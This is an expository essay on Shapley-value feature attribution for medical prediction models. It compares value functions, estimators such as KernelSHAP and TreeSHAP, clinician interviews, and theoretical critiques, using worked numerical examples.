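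For the cancer problem, they used measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukemia. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding random noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a linear model and ranked the genes by their average share. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 at every point in the list.

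This happens because they used the lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, possibly the wrong one, and give the others a weight of zero. The marginal average accurately reflects that choice, but this is little help to a biologist who wants to know which genes to test next. The conditional average spreads the credit over the group. Chen and colleagues also tried a related method, the elastic net, which spreads the weights over correlated genes during training, and found that marginal attributions then reflected the correlations better. Someone who wants to learn about the data may therefore do as well by changing the model as by changing the value function.

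Kumar and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2020. According to Chen and colleagues, they saw the existence of two approaches as an irreconcilable problem for using Shapley values to explain predictions. Chen and colleagues reply that each approach is meaningful in the right setting. This answers the charge that the method is incoherent, but the user still has to know what the numbers measure.

The marginal average seems the better choice in most cases for a physician checking a prediction. If she notices that a patient's body weight was entered wrongly, she needs to know whether it affected the score, and a conditional attribution could give credit to the weight even if the model never used it. The conditional average is more useful to a researcher studying the disease.

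Researchers have not settled on one convention. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional version "has become standard", while *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calls the marginal version standard. Two hospitals could therefore show different "SHAP values" for the same model and patient.

### Leaving words out of a text

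Leaving a feature out is a different problem for text, because a word has no average value. Software usually either deletes the missing words or replaces each with a placeholder that stands for a hidden word. Both methods use a fixed baseline, which is an empty text for deletion and a row of placeholders for replacement.

We can leave a word out by deleting it or by replacing it with a placeholder, but neither method is neutral. Deleting "no" from "no chest pain" leaves a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning. A placeholder keeps the remaining words in position, but it may never have appeared in the model's training data.

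*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared the two on a small language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and, in a separate task, how urgently an invented emergency patient needed care. Delaunay used KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method from the SHAP family, to rank the words in 100 inputs by importance. He then removed the top-ranked words, from 1% to 50% of the input in several steps, and measured the average drop in the probability of the model's original answer. A larger drop suggests that the ranking found words the model depended on.

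| Task | Ranking of words | Average drop, words deleted | Average drop, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Sentence pairs | Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |
| Emergency patients | KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| Emergency patients | Random | 0.056 | 0.111 |

Delaunay concludes that placeholders make attributions less faithful because they are foreign to the model. The random rankings support part of this, since replacing arbitrary words with placeholders lowered the probability more than deleting them did. The placeholders themselves therefore seem to disrupt the model. On the sentence pairs, KernelSHAP's lead over a random ranking shrank from 0.46 to 0.29.

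But the score also depends on how the words are removed, so a higher score with deletion doesn't prove that deletion explains the model more accurately. The results come from a preprint by a single researcher, and this comparison covers only the smallest of the five models he studied. Still, they show that the choice of removal method, which seems minor, can change how good an explanation looks.

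### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanations of the same prediction may list different features or rank them differently. Krishna and colleagues called this the "disagreement problem" in the title of a 2022 paper. Some disagreement comes from estimation error and would disappear with more computation. But more computation would not remove the disagreement in the diabetes example, because the shares (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) are all exact answers to different questions.

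In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians what they make of such disagreements. Between February and July 2024, they interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a hospital's early warning system will raise an alarm. For two patients, it showed the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods.

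The model's predictions were correct for both patients, but the two methods explained them differently. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and the other method didn't list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not trouble the clinicians much, as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to examine the patient, and that they would consider it along with everything else they knew. Six said accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong. Three said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and three warned that ambiguous factors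 could cause confusion. The clinicians raised these points in open conversation, so those who didn't mention a point may still have agreed with it.

This attitude makes sense for staff who use an alert only as a reason to check the patient. They will take the patient's pulse and blood pressure themselves, so a wrong list of factors does little harm. The interviews are weaker evidence about clinicians who need the explanation to decide whether to believe the alert. Every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so nobody had to use an explanation to catch a mistake. The clinicians were also a small group recruited through professional contacts, and they viewed a prototype on a screen, without a patient to treat.

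Twelve of them said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one of the two methods because it matched what the doctor already believed about the patient. This is a poor way to choose between explanations, since the less plausible list may be the one that is faithful to the model.

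## Computing attributions when there are too many coalitions

The Shapley value requires the model's output for every coalition, and each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions. The hospital example had three features and therefore eight coalitions. Ten features give 1,024, and 30 give more than a billion.

Each of those outputs can require many runs of the model. With the marginal average, software fills in the missing features from a background sample, say 100 earlier patients, and runs the model once per patient. If one run takes a thousandth of a second, explaining a prediction takes less than two minutes with ten features and more than three years with 30.

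Most software therefore estimates the shares from a sample of coalitions. For some types of model, particularly decision trees, it can use the model's structure to compute the exact shares quickly.

### Sampling orders

Because the Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, it can be estimated by averaging over a random sample of orders. The computer shuffles the features, starts from the base value and adds the features one by one, recording how much each changes the output. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages the changes for each feature. With 30 features, each order needs only 31 outputs, and the changes add up to the correct total even for a single order.

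The individual shares are less reliable. For the hospital patient, age adds anything from 0.10 to 0.26 depending on the order, so an estimate from one random order is typically off by about 0.07. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 44 orders, and to 0.001 about 4,400. A small sample distorts small shares the most, relative to their size. If the computer drew only the orders (A, S, D) and (S, A, D), diabetes would get 0.06, twice its true share.

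It helps to follow each order with its reverse. The order A, S, D gives age 0.10, scan severity 0.30 and diabetes 0.06, and the order D, S, A gives them 0.26, 0.20 and 0. The averages are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.03, which are the exact Shapley values. An interaction between two features is credited to whichever joins later, so averaging an order with its reverse splits the interaction equally. Two orders are enough in this example because no interaction involves all three features.

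### KernelSHAP: the shares as a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the shares together. Any set of shares gives a predicted output for every coalition, namely the base value plus the shares of the features present. KernelSHAP chooses the shares whose predictions come closest to the black box's outputs, by minimizing

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − φ₀ − (sum of φᵢ for the features i in S) ]²

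over the coalitions S. The weight of each coalition is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, the weights are:

| Features in the coalition | Number of coalitions of each size | Weight of each coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 10 | 0.1000 |
| 2 or 8 | 45 | 0.0125 |
| 3 or 7 | 120 | 0.0036 |
| 4 or 6 | 210 | 0.0018 |
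| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 |

Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the largest finite weights. The weight formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. This forces φ₀ to equal the base value and the shares to add up to the prediction minus the base value. A computer can't use an infinite weight, so some programs substitute a large number, such as the million that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions. Lundberg and Lee instead use the two conditions to eliminate two of the unknowns.

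With KernelSHAP's weights, the regression that best fits all coalitions provably gives exactly the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) explains that other weights produce other ways of dividing the total. LIME also fits a weighted regression, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so it generally doesn't produce Shapley values.

With three features, all six remaining coalitions have a weight of 1/3, and we can do the regression for the hospital patient by hand. Age alone raises the output by 0.10, suggesting a share of 0.10. Scan severity and diabetes together raise it by 0.20, which leaves 0.26 of the 0.46 for age. The best fit for age is halfway between 0.10 and 0.26, at 0.18. Scan severity gets 0.25, halfway between 0.20 and 0.30, and diabetes gets 0.03, halfway between 0 and 0.06. These shares add up to 0.46, so they also meet the condition on the total.

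The linear regression doesn't require the black box to be linear. It recovers the exact shares for the hospital model even though that model has two interactions. Ferrettini and colleagues are therefore wrong to list local linearity among KernelSHAP's restrictive assumptions. Lundberg and Lee mention linearity only as an optional way to simplify the calculation of v(S).

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample. The package described in *shapr* draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and full ones. Each model output helps to estimate every feature's share. In a small comparison in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, regression was much more accurate than averaging over sampled feature orders, both for a dense decision tree with 10 features and a tree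 that used only 3 of 100.

### TreeSHAP: using the structure of decision trees

Attributions for a model made of decision trees, such as eCART, can be computed without sampling. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes path-dependent TreeSHAP as the most widely used method. This method uses patient counts stored in the trees to fill in missing features.

Suppose a decision tree trained on 100 patients first splits on whether the respiratory rate is above 24. For the 80 patients whose rate was not, the tree predicts a risk of 0.05. It splits the other 20 on whether the patient is on oxygen, and predicts a risk of 0.50 for the ten who were and 0.20 for the ten who were not. We want to explain the prediction of 0.50 for a patient who has a respiratory rate above 24 and is on oxygen.

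If a feature is known, we follow the patient's branch. If it is missing, we follow both branches and weight them by the proportion of training patients who took each. With nothing known, the output is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11

With only the respiratory rate known, the patient goes to the second question and the output is the average of 0.50 and 0.20, which is 0.35. With only oxygen known, the output is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14. The Shapley values are therefore 0.30 for the respiratory rate and 0.09 for oxygen.

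TreeSHAP reaches these numbers by working through the tree's end points, or leaves, one at a time:

| Leaf | Risk | Share of respiratory rate | Share of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow breathing | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Fast breathing, on oxygen | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Fast breathing, no oxygen | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Total | | **0.30** | **0.09** |

Each leaf is a small coalitional game, in which a coalition's output is the leaf's risk multiplied by the weight that reaches the leaf. Only the features on the path to the leaf matter, and the rest are null players. A path of six questions therefore involves at most six features, even if the model has 97. By additivity, a feature's share for the whole model is the sum of its shares from all the leaves of all the trees. The computing time is proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of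 the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and six levels each, that is roughly two million steps.

But the shares depend on how the tree is arranged. Suppose ten of the 80 patients who breathed slowly were also on oxygen. We can build a second tree that starts with the oxygen question and gives every patient the same risk as before. Of the 20 patients on oxygen, half breathed fast, so the output with only oxygen known is now (0.50 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275 instead of 0.14. The two trees make identical predictions, but oxygen's share has more than doubled:

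| Method | Share of respiratory rate | Share of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, respiratory rate first | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Path-dependent, oxygen first | 0.1875 | 0.2025 |
| Background sample, either tree | 0.255 | 0.135 |

The last row comes from the other common version of TreeSHAP. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes this version as taking the missing values from a background dataset, running the model and averaging the results. This marginal average depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for both trees. This version takes longer because its running time also depends on the size of the background sample. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the path-dependent version is inconsistent and attribute its popularity to its speed. A physician given a path-dependent explanation could not know that arranging the same rule differently would have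 changed it.

Their own method makes the path-dependent version faster. It calculates a feature's Shapley value by treating each of the other features as known with probability p, then averaging the feature's expected contribution over all values of p from 0 to 1. For the leaf with a risk of 0.50, the respiratory rate adds 0.20 if oxygen is missing and 0.40 if it is known, so its expected contribution is 0.20 + 0.20p, and its share is the average, 0.30. For trees, the expected contribution is always a polynomial in p, and a standard numerical technique can average it from a few well-chosen values of p. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values were enough to match the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In 12 tests, their method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. They have added it to XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees.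 The method computes the same quantity as the original, so it doesn't remove the inconsistency.

### Better estimators for other models

Neural networks lack such structure, as do models that people can run but not inspect. For these models, researchers have mainly tried to make the attributions more accurate without using more coalitions.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why it helps to sample each coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. The paper proves that the Shapley value depends only on the differences between the model's outputs for such pairs. If we added 0.05 to the hospital model's output for age alone and to its output for scan severity and diabetes, all three shares would stay the same. Sampling in pairs cancels any amount common to both outputs. Pairing an order with its reverse has the same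 effect, because the reversed order passes through the complements of the original coalitions.

The OddSHAP estimator first fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs to find which interactions seem important. It then runs a regression like KernelSHAP's, with added terms for those interactions. It writes interactions in a form where those among an even number of features cancel out of the Shapley value, so it can ignore them and use its sample to estimate the rest.

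Fumagalli and colleagues compared 11 estimators on eight models with 14 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions from each. With about 100 coalitions per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank. On a model with 79 features from health survey data, its mean squared error with 5,864 coalitions was 0.000058, compared with 0.00062 for LeverageSHAP (an improved version of KernelSHAP) and 0.0035 for sampled orders. With 10,000 coalitions, LeverageSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times as large as OddSHAP's. OddSHAP was not the best on every model, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions unless the user limits the interactions.

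To measure these errors, the researchers computed the exact shares by running every coalition for the two neural networks, which had 14 and 16 features, and by using TreeSHAP for the other models. Every test with more than 16 features was therefore on boosted trees, which don't need an estimator because TreeSHAP computes their shares exactly. The results may not carry over to large neural networks. One rival method, which ignores interactions among five or more features, did well on most of the tree models but poorly on both networks.

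Another approach is to choose the coalitions as the results come in. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to predict the output of each untried coalition and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The method then runs the pair of complementary coalitions expected to reduce the uncertainty about the shares the most. An earlier version needed fewer coalitions than fixed sampling schemes, but could take hours or days to choose them. *ShapleyOG* makes this choice up to 1,634 times faster. On average, it now gives more accurate estimates than fixed schemes in the same total time if each output takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand outputs are enough. If an output takes only a thousandth of a second, it makes more sense to run extra coalitions than to spend time choosing them.

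### Provable bounds for neural networks

A single estimate does not show how wrong it might be. Boetius and colleagues developed VeriSHAP, a method that gives a lower and an upper limit for each share and guarantees that the true value lies between them.

VeriSHAP uses methods from neural network verification, which aims to prove facts about every output a network could produce. It starts with all coalitions in one set and passes a range of possible inputs through the network, layer by layer, to get a range that must contain every output. This range is usually too wide to be useful, so VeriSHAP splits the set into coalitions with and without a certain feature and calculates a narrower range for each. It keeps splitting where the uncertainty is greatest. A simple formula gives the total Shapley weight of each set, so VeriSHAP can add up the ranges to get limits on every feature's share. If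 the network behaves linearly within a set, the limits meet and that set needs no further splitting.

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimized program that evaluates every coalition. That program was faster on small problems, taking 4 and 9 seconds on two datasets where VeriSHAP took 18 and 20, but it ran out of memory beyond about a million coalitions. VeriSHAP found exact shares for a network with 25 features, or 33 million coalitions, in 316 seconds. For a network with 30 features, it took 49 seconds to get every share to within 10% of the network's output and 322 seconds to get within 1%, but it did not find exact values in the ten minutes allowed. For one with 60 features, it got within 10% in 13 seconds but never reached 1%. On three datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not produce tight bounds.

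For the hospital patient's prediction of 0.86, an error of up to 10% of the output would be as much as 0.086 in either direction. Diabetes has a true share of 0.03, so the limits might not show whether it raised or lowered the risk. They would still show that the scan raised it.

KernelSHAP is much faster than VeriSHAP for a single estimate. But to see how much its estimates varied, Boetius and colleagues had to run it 100 times. On one dataset this took 346 seconds, while VeriSHAP found the exact shares in 25 seconds. VeriSHAP's guarantee covers only the calculation, so the exact shares may still not answer the user's question if the marginal average is the wrong value function for it.

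### Computing only some coalitions

Ferrettini and colleagues deliberately leave out most of the coalitions. *Improving on coalitional prediction explanation*, the conference paper that their 2021 work extends, describes lack of trust as the main obstacle to non-experts using machine learning, and existing explanations as too slow to compute.

The depth-k shortcut uses only coalitions with at most k features. In the notation used so far, the share of feature i is

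φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / (k × (n − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers the coalitions S without i that have fewer than k features. Each size of S has a total weight of 1/k. If k equals n, this is the Shapley value. If k is 1, each feature gets what it adds on its own. With 30 features, depth 2 needs 465 coalitions and depth 3 needs 4,525, apart from the empty one.

The shares may no longer add up to the correct total. For the hospital patient, depth 2 gives 0.14 to age, 0.225 to scan severity and 0.015 to diabetes, which comes to 0.38 instead of 0.46. The missing 0.08 comes from the full set of three features, which depth 2 excludes.

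Ferrettini and colleagues' main proposal is to sort related features into groups and compute only coalitions whose members all belong to the same group. (They call the groups themselves "coalitions".) Groups may overlap. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ Σ [ |S|! × (|g| − |S| − 1)! / D ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The outer sum covers the groups g that contain feature i, and the inner sum covers the subsets S of g that exclude i. D is the sum of |g|! over those groups. If i belongs to only one group, D is |g|!, and the formula gives the ordinary Shapley value within that group.

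Suppose we put age and scan severity in one group and diabetes in its own. Age gets ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15, scan severity gets ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.25, and diabetes gets 0. These add up to 0.40, leaving 0.06 of the 0.46 unassigned. That 0.06 is the interaction between age and diabetes, which are in different groups. Scan severity's share is correct because it interacts only with age. A physician would conclude that diabetes had no effect, although it raised this patient's predicted risk.

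Using two overlapping groups, one of age and scan severity and another of age and diabetes, gives diabetes its correct share of 0.03 but lowers age's share to 0.14, further from its true share of 0.18. Age gets 0.15 in one group and 0.13 in the other, and the formula averages the two when it should add up the separate interactions. This leaves 0.04 unassigned, even though the groups cover every interaction in the model.

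### How to find the groups

Ferrettini and colleagues look for groups in the data, before they explain any prediction. They tried several methods:

- **Principal component analysis** replaces the features with weighted combinations that capture most of the variation in the data. Features with large weights in the same combination form a group.
- **Spearman's rank correlation** measures how closely two features rank the patients in the same order. It can detect a curved relationship as long as one feature keeps rising or falling with the other. Each feature forms a group with the ones it correlates with most strongly.
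- **The variance inflation factor** is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the proportion of a feature's variation that a linear regression can predict from the other features. A factor of 10, a common warning level, means 90%. If removing one feature sharply lowers the factor of another, the two belong together.

Another method reversed the correlation and inflation methods by grouping the features that are *least* related, on the theory that strongly related features mostly repeat the same information. A further method scrambled the model's inputs to find interactions, but it usually took longer than computing every coalition.

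Correlation between features doesn't show whether they interact in the model. Fever and cough could be uncorrelated, yet a model that flags only patients with both would depend on their interaction. The effects of two highly correlated features might simply add up. Grouping by correlation makes more sense when a coalition's value is computed by retraining the model on only its features, as Ferrettini and colleagues do. When two features carry the same information, a model trained on either one does nearly as well as a model trained on both, so how much one adds depends on whether the other is present. The groups also stay the same when a hospital changes its model, because they are based on the data alone.

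An expert can choose the groups instead. Patil and Främling (2023), in *Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?*, suggest that for a car insurance model, an insurance specialist might combine age, profession and driving experience into "customer profile", and mileage and value into "vehicle profile". This grouping is meant to explain a prediction in terms of broader concepts, not to save time.

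### The test on 243 datasets

Ferrettini and colleagues tested their methods on 243 public datasets with at most nine features, so that they could also compute every coalition. On each dataset, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a curved boundary. As a reference, they used the Shapley value with a model retrained for every coalition. They calculated each method's error by adding up the absolute differences between its shares and the reference shares, then dividing by twice the square root of the number of features. The hospital example with age and scan severity in one group would have an error of about 0.017.

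Greater depth reduced the error. For random forests, the group methods that used about a quarter of all coalitions had running times between those of depth 2 and depth 3, and were more accurate than depth 3. Grouping by principal components was fastest. The reverse inflation method was most accurate, but it also produced the largest groups, so its accuracy may have little to do with how it chose them. For support vector machines, some group methods took longer than the full computation on the smaller datasets because they spent time adjusting the group sizes.

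The SHAP methods did worse than one might expect. TreeSHAP's error was between those of depth 4 and depth 5, and it took longer on average than the full computation. On support vector machines, KernelSHAP was about 40 times slower than the full computation.

The error scores are unfair to SHAP because it explains the trained model and fills in the missing features, while the reference trains new models without them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that different ways of representing missing features can produce divergent attributions. Even a perfect estimate under one can then look wrong under another. In the diabetes example, the exact marginal shares of 0.5 and 0 would have an error of about 0.18 on Ferrettini and colleagues' measure, because retraining gives 0.25 each. The experiment therefore can't show how much of SHAP's error comes from poor estimation.

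Comparisons between the group methods and the depth-k shortcut don't have this problem, since both are meant to approximate the reference. These comparisons support the idea that choosing related features is better than only limiting coalition size.

The timings are a poor guide to models with more features. With nine features, the full computation trains at most 511 models and can reuse them for every patient in the dataset. KernelSHAP requires no further training but starts again for each patient. With 30 features, the full computation would need more than a billion models, while KernelSHAP could still work with a few thousand sampled coalitions, so it would be much faster.

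With 30 features, the group methods would also need different settings, because a quarter of all coalitions would be 268 million, up from 128 with nine features. Six separate groups of five features would need only 186 models, but that is less than a millionth of the coalitions, and we can't judge the accuracy of the result from tests that used a tenth or more. Ferrettini and colleagues acknowledge that with more features they would have no complete computation to check their results against.

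The group formula does not require retraining. A hospital could use it with the marginal average to explain the model it actually runs, though correlation would then be a less natural way to choose the groups.

### Covid-19 patients in Créteil

Ferrettini and colleagues then compared one of their methods with KernelSHAP on the 409 Covid-19 patients from Créteil. Of these, 176 (43%) deteriorated, meaning they needed mechanical ventilation or resuscitation, went into septic shock, developed acute respiratory distress syndrome or died in hospital.

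Their random forest was right 74% of the time, while always predicting no deterioration would be right for 57% of the 409 patients. Of the patients it flagged, 80% deteriorated, and it flagged 69% of those who did. (These figures fit together only if more than half of the patients in the test deteriorated, so they may come from a subset with more severe cases.)

With ten features, there are 1,024 coalitions. One method groups the features by rank correlation and uses about a quarter of the coalitions. It computed attributions for the whole dataset in 51 seconds, compared with more than 18 minutes for KernelSHAP.

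Patient A was the obese 54-year-old man with a clear scan, for whom the model predicted no deterioration. According to both methods, the scan and his age supported the prediction most. The absence of cardiovascular disease supported the prediction under the group method but counted against it under KernelSHAP, as if not having the disease made deterioration more likely.

KernelSHAP and the group method also gave different attributions for patient B, a 76-year-old man with diabetes and the worst possible scan score. KernelSHAP attributed the prediction overwhelmingly to the scan, while the group method also gave substantial shares to his insulin treatment, sex and age. Over the whole cohort, the group method gave cardiovascular disease and cancer more influence than KernelSHAP, which gave them almost none.

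Ferrettini and colleagues prefer the group method's explanations because cardiovascular disease is a known risk factor for severe Covid-19. This makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to the model, since a model trained on 409 patients may well have learned something that contradicts medical knowledge. If an explanation of the pneumonia models had reversed the effect of asthma to match doctors' expectations, it would have hidden a dangerous error.

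The two methods might both be right. Suppose heart disease is more common in older patients. The original forest could then rely on age and barely use heart disease, so the marginal share for heart disease would be close to zero. A forest retrained without age would have to rely more on heart disease, and the group method would give heart disease a larger share. Training a random forest also involves chance, so retraining alone may cause some small differences.

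With ten features, the researchers could have checked this directly by running the original forest on all 1,024 coalitions and calculating patient A's exact marginal shares. If his healthy heart still counted against the prediction, KernelSHAP would have described the forest correctly, and a physician would have good reason to doubt the forest.

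## What an attribution does not tell the user

Even if the researchers had calculated exact shares for the patient in Créteil, a physician would still have to interpret them. She might take a share of zero for his healthy heart to mean that it didn't matter, or assume that the feature with the largest share was the one to change. Researchers make such inferences too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that those criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival.

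### A share of zero for the feature that matters

Suppose a model scores patients from two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The features are independent and each value is equally likely, so the marginal and conditional averages agree. For a patient with both features, (1, 1), the value function gives:

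| Known features | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 0.375 |
| x₁ | (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | (0.25 + 0) / 2 | 0.125 |
| x₁ and x₂ | the prediction itself | 0.25 |

The Shapley values are therefore

φ₁ = ½ (0.25 − 0.375) + ½ (0.25 − 0.125) = 0

φ₂ = ½ (0.125 − 0.375) + ½ (0.25 − 0.25) = −0.125

Changing x₁ alone to 0 lowers the score from 0.25 to 0, while changing x₂ alone to 0 leaves it at 0.25. Only x₁ affects the score on its own, yet its share is zero. A user who wants to lower the score would therefore be wrong to choose x₂, even though it has the largest share.

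The attribution for x₁ is zero because its two contributions cancel. Learning x₁ lowers the expected score by 0.125 if x₂ is unknown and raises it by 0.125 if x₂ is known. The share of x₂ comes entirely from the order in which x₂ is learned first. At that point the average still includes patients who, unlike this one, don't have x₁, and for them x₂ determines whether the score is 0 or 1.

The example is rescaled from one in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). The paper also describes the same problem in a continuous model, whose score cannot jump when a feature changes slightly.

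A feature can get a share of zero even without an interaction. In a linear model, a patient's blood pressure gets a share of zero if it is exactly average, although any change in it would change the score.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trace the cancellation to the value function, which can fall as well as rise when a feature joins. They contrast this with a global measure, the proportion of the variation in outcomes that a set of features explains, which never falls when another feature joins. If we apply that measure to the example's scores, x₁ accounts for a third of the variation across patients and x₂ for two thirds. Nothing cancels, but these figures describe the patients as a group and don't explain any one patient's score.

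### A share for a feature the prediction did not use

Suppose a model flags patients on oxygen when their respiratory rate is high, and other patients when their heart rate is high. Again, the three features are independent and each value is equally likely. One patient on oxygen has a normal respiratory rate and a high heart rate, so the model outputs 0.

The base value is 0.5, and the shares are −0.25 for oxygen, −0.375 for the respiratory rate and +0.125 for the heart rate. The model did not use the heart rate for this prediction, though a physician would think from its share that the fast heart rate had counted against the patient. The heart rate gets its share from coalitions in which oxygen is unknown, where half of the averaged patients are not on oxygen.

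Amoukou and Brunel show that a feature can get a share of the attribution even when the formula used for the prediction doesn't include it. This can happen in models that apply different linear formulas in different regions, as many neural networks do. In their example, one feature decides which of two formulas applies, and a feature that appears only in the unused formula gets a share proportional to how often that formula applies. They call some of these features globally irrelevant, meaning that the features play no part in separating the regions. A feature that appears in none of the formulas and separates no regions gets zero when the features are independent.

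An alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse a model predicts each patient's outcome after it is retrained without a feature. It then groups patients with similar results and gives each patient the group's average. This avoids some of the influence of distant cases, but it requires retraining the model for every feature and measures the feature's effect on predictive accuracy rather than on one patient's score.

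### Features that guarantee a prediction

The oxygen model has the same logical form as an example in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). The paper defines an explanation as a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any value were removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the patient on oxygen, her being on oxygen and her normal respiratory rate together guarantee an output of 0, so her heart rate is irrelevant. In the example with two features, x₁ = 1 alone guarantees a score of 0.25, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not.

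Huang and Marques-Silva found models whose exact Shapley values gave irrelevant features more weight than relevant ones, or gave relevant features no weight. They assumed that all features were yes-or-no and that every combination of values was equally likely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such models exist for any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves open how common they are. Huang and Marques-Silva later covered features with more than two values and models with more than two classes in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extended the definitions to numerical scores by treating two scores as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold.

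One objection is that relevance and attribution measure different things, so a mismatch between them proves nothing. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that a feature with no role in guaranteeing the prediction should get no importance, and add that the smallest changes that alter a prediction never include such a feature. Their reply is a good one for a user who wants to know what kept the score where it was.

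But an irrelevant feature can matter for other purposes. A patient who wants to move from 0.25 to 1 in the example has to change both features, including the irrelevant x₂. Whether a feature counts as relevant also depends on the threshold. If we ignore differences of up to 0.3, the drop from 0.25 to 0 no longer counts. Either feature alone then guarantees a similar score, so both become relevant.

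He and Shaposhnik, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, acknowledge the criticisms but also defend SHAP by citing its "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in discoveries reported in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues answer, correctly, that popularity doesn't establish rigor, but a method with known counterexamples can still work well on most models people use. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further and predicts that Shapley-based explanations will inevitably lead decision makers to overlook important features. That prediction requires evidence about how people make decisions, and the paper's argument is about the Shapley values themselves.

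### A corrected score and what it loses

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep Shapley's formula and trace the problem to the value function. One of their replacements gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the two-feature example, x₁ alone is worth 1 and x₂ alone is worth 0, so their shares are 1 and 0. With this value function, a feature gets a positive share if it is relevant and zero if it isn't.

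These shares no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the score, or by how much. They also depend on the chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, x₁ and x₂ get half each.

Verifying a guarantee can require checking every possible patient, which is impractical for complex models. For such models, nuSHAP, the software for the corrected scores, searches for exceptions only in a sample of cases, so it can miss a patient for whom the guarantee fails.

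Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 for no overlap among the top five features to 1 for identical lists. Average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the results on the large datasets better than those on the small ones. The disagreement shows that the choice of what to measure affects the rankings in practice, but not that SHAP measures its intended quantity incorrectly.

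### Which way the score would move

A positive share doesn't mean raising the feature would raise the score. Low blood pressure is dangerous, so a patient with low pressure may get a positive share for it, even though raising it would lower her score. In a linear model, the physician can work out the direction by checking whether the value is above or below average. A positive share for a below-average value means the score falls as the feature rises.

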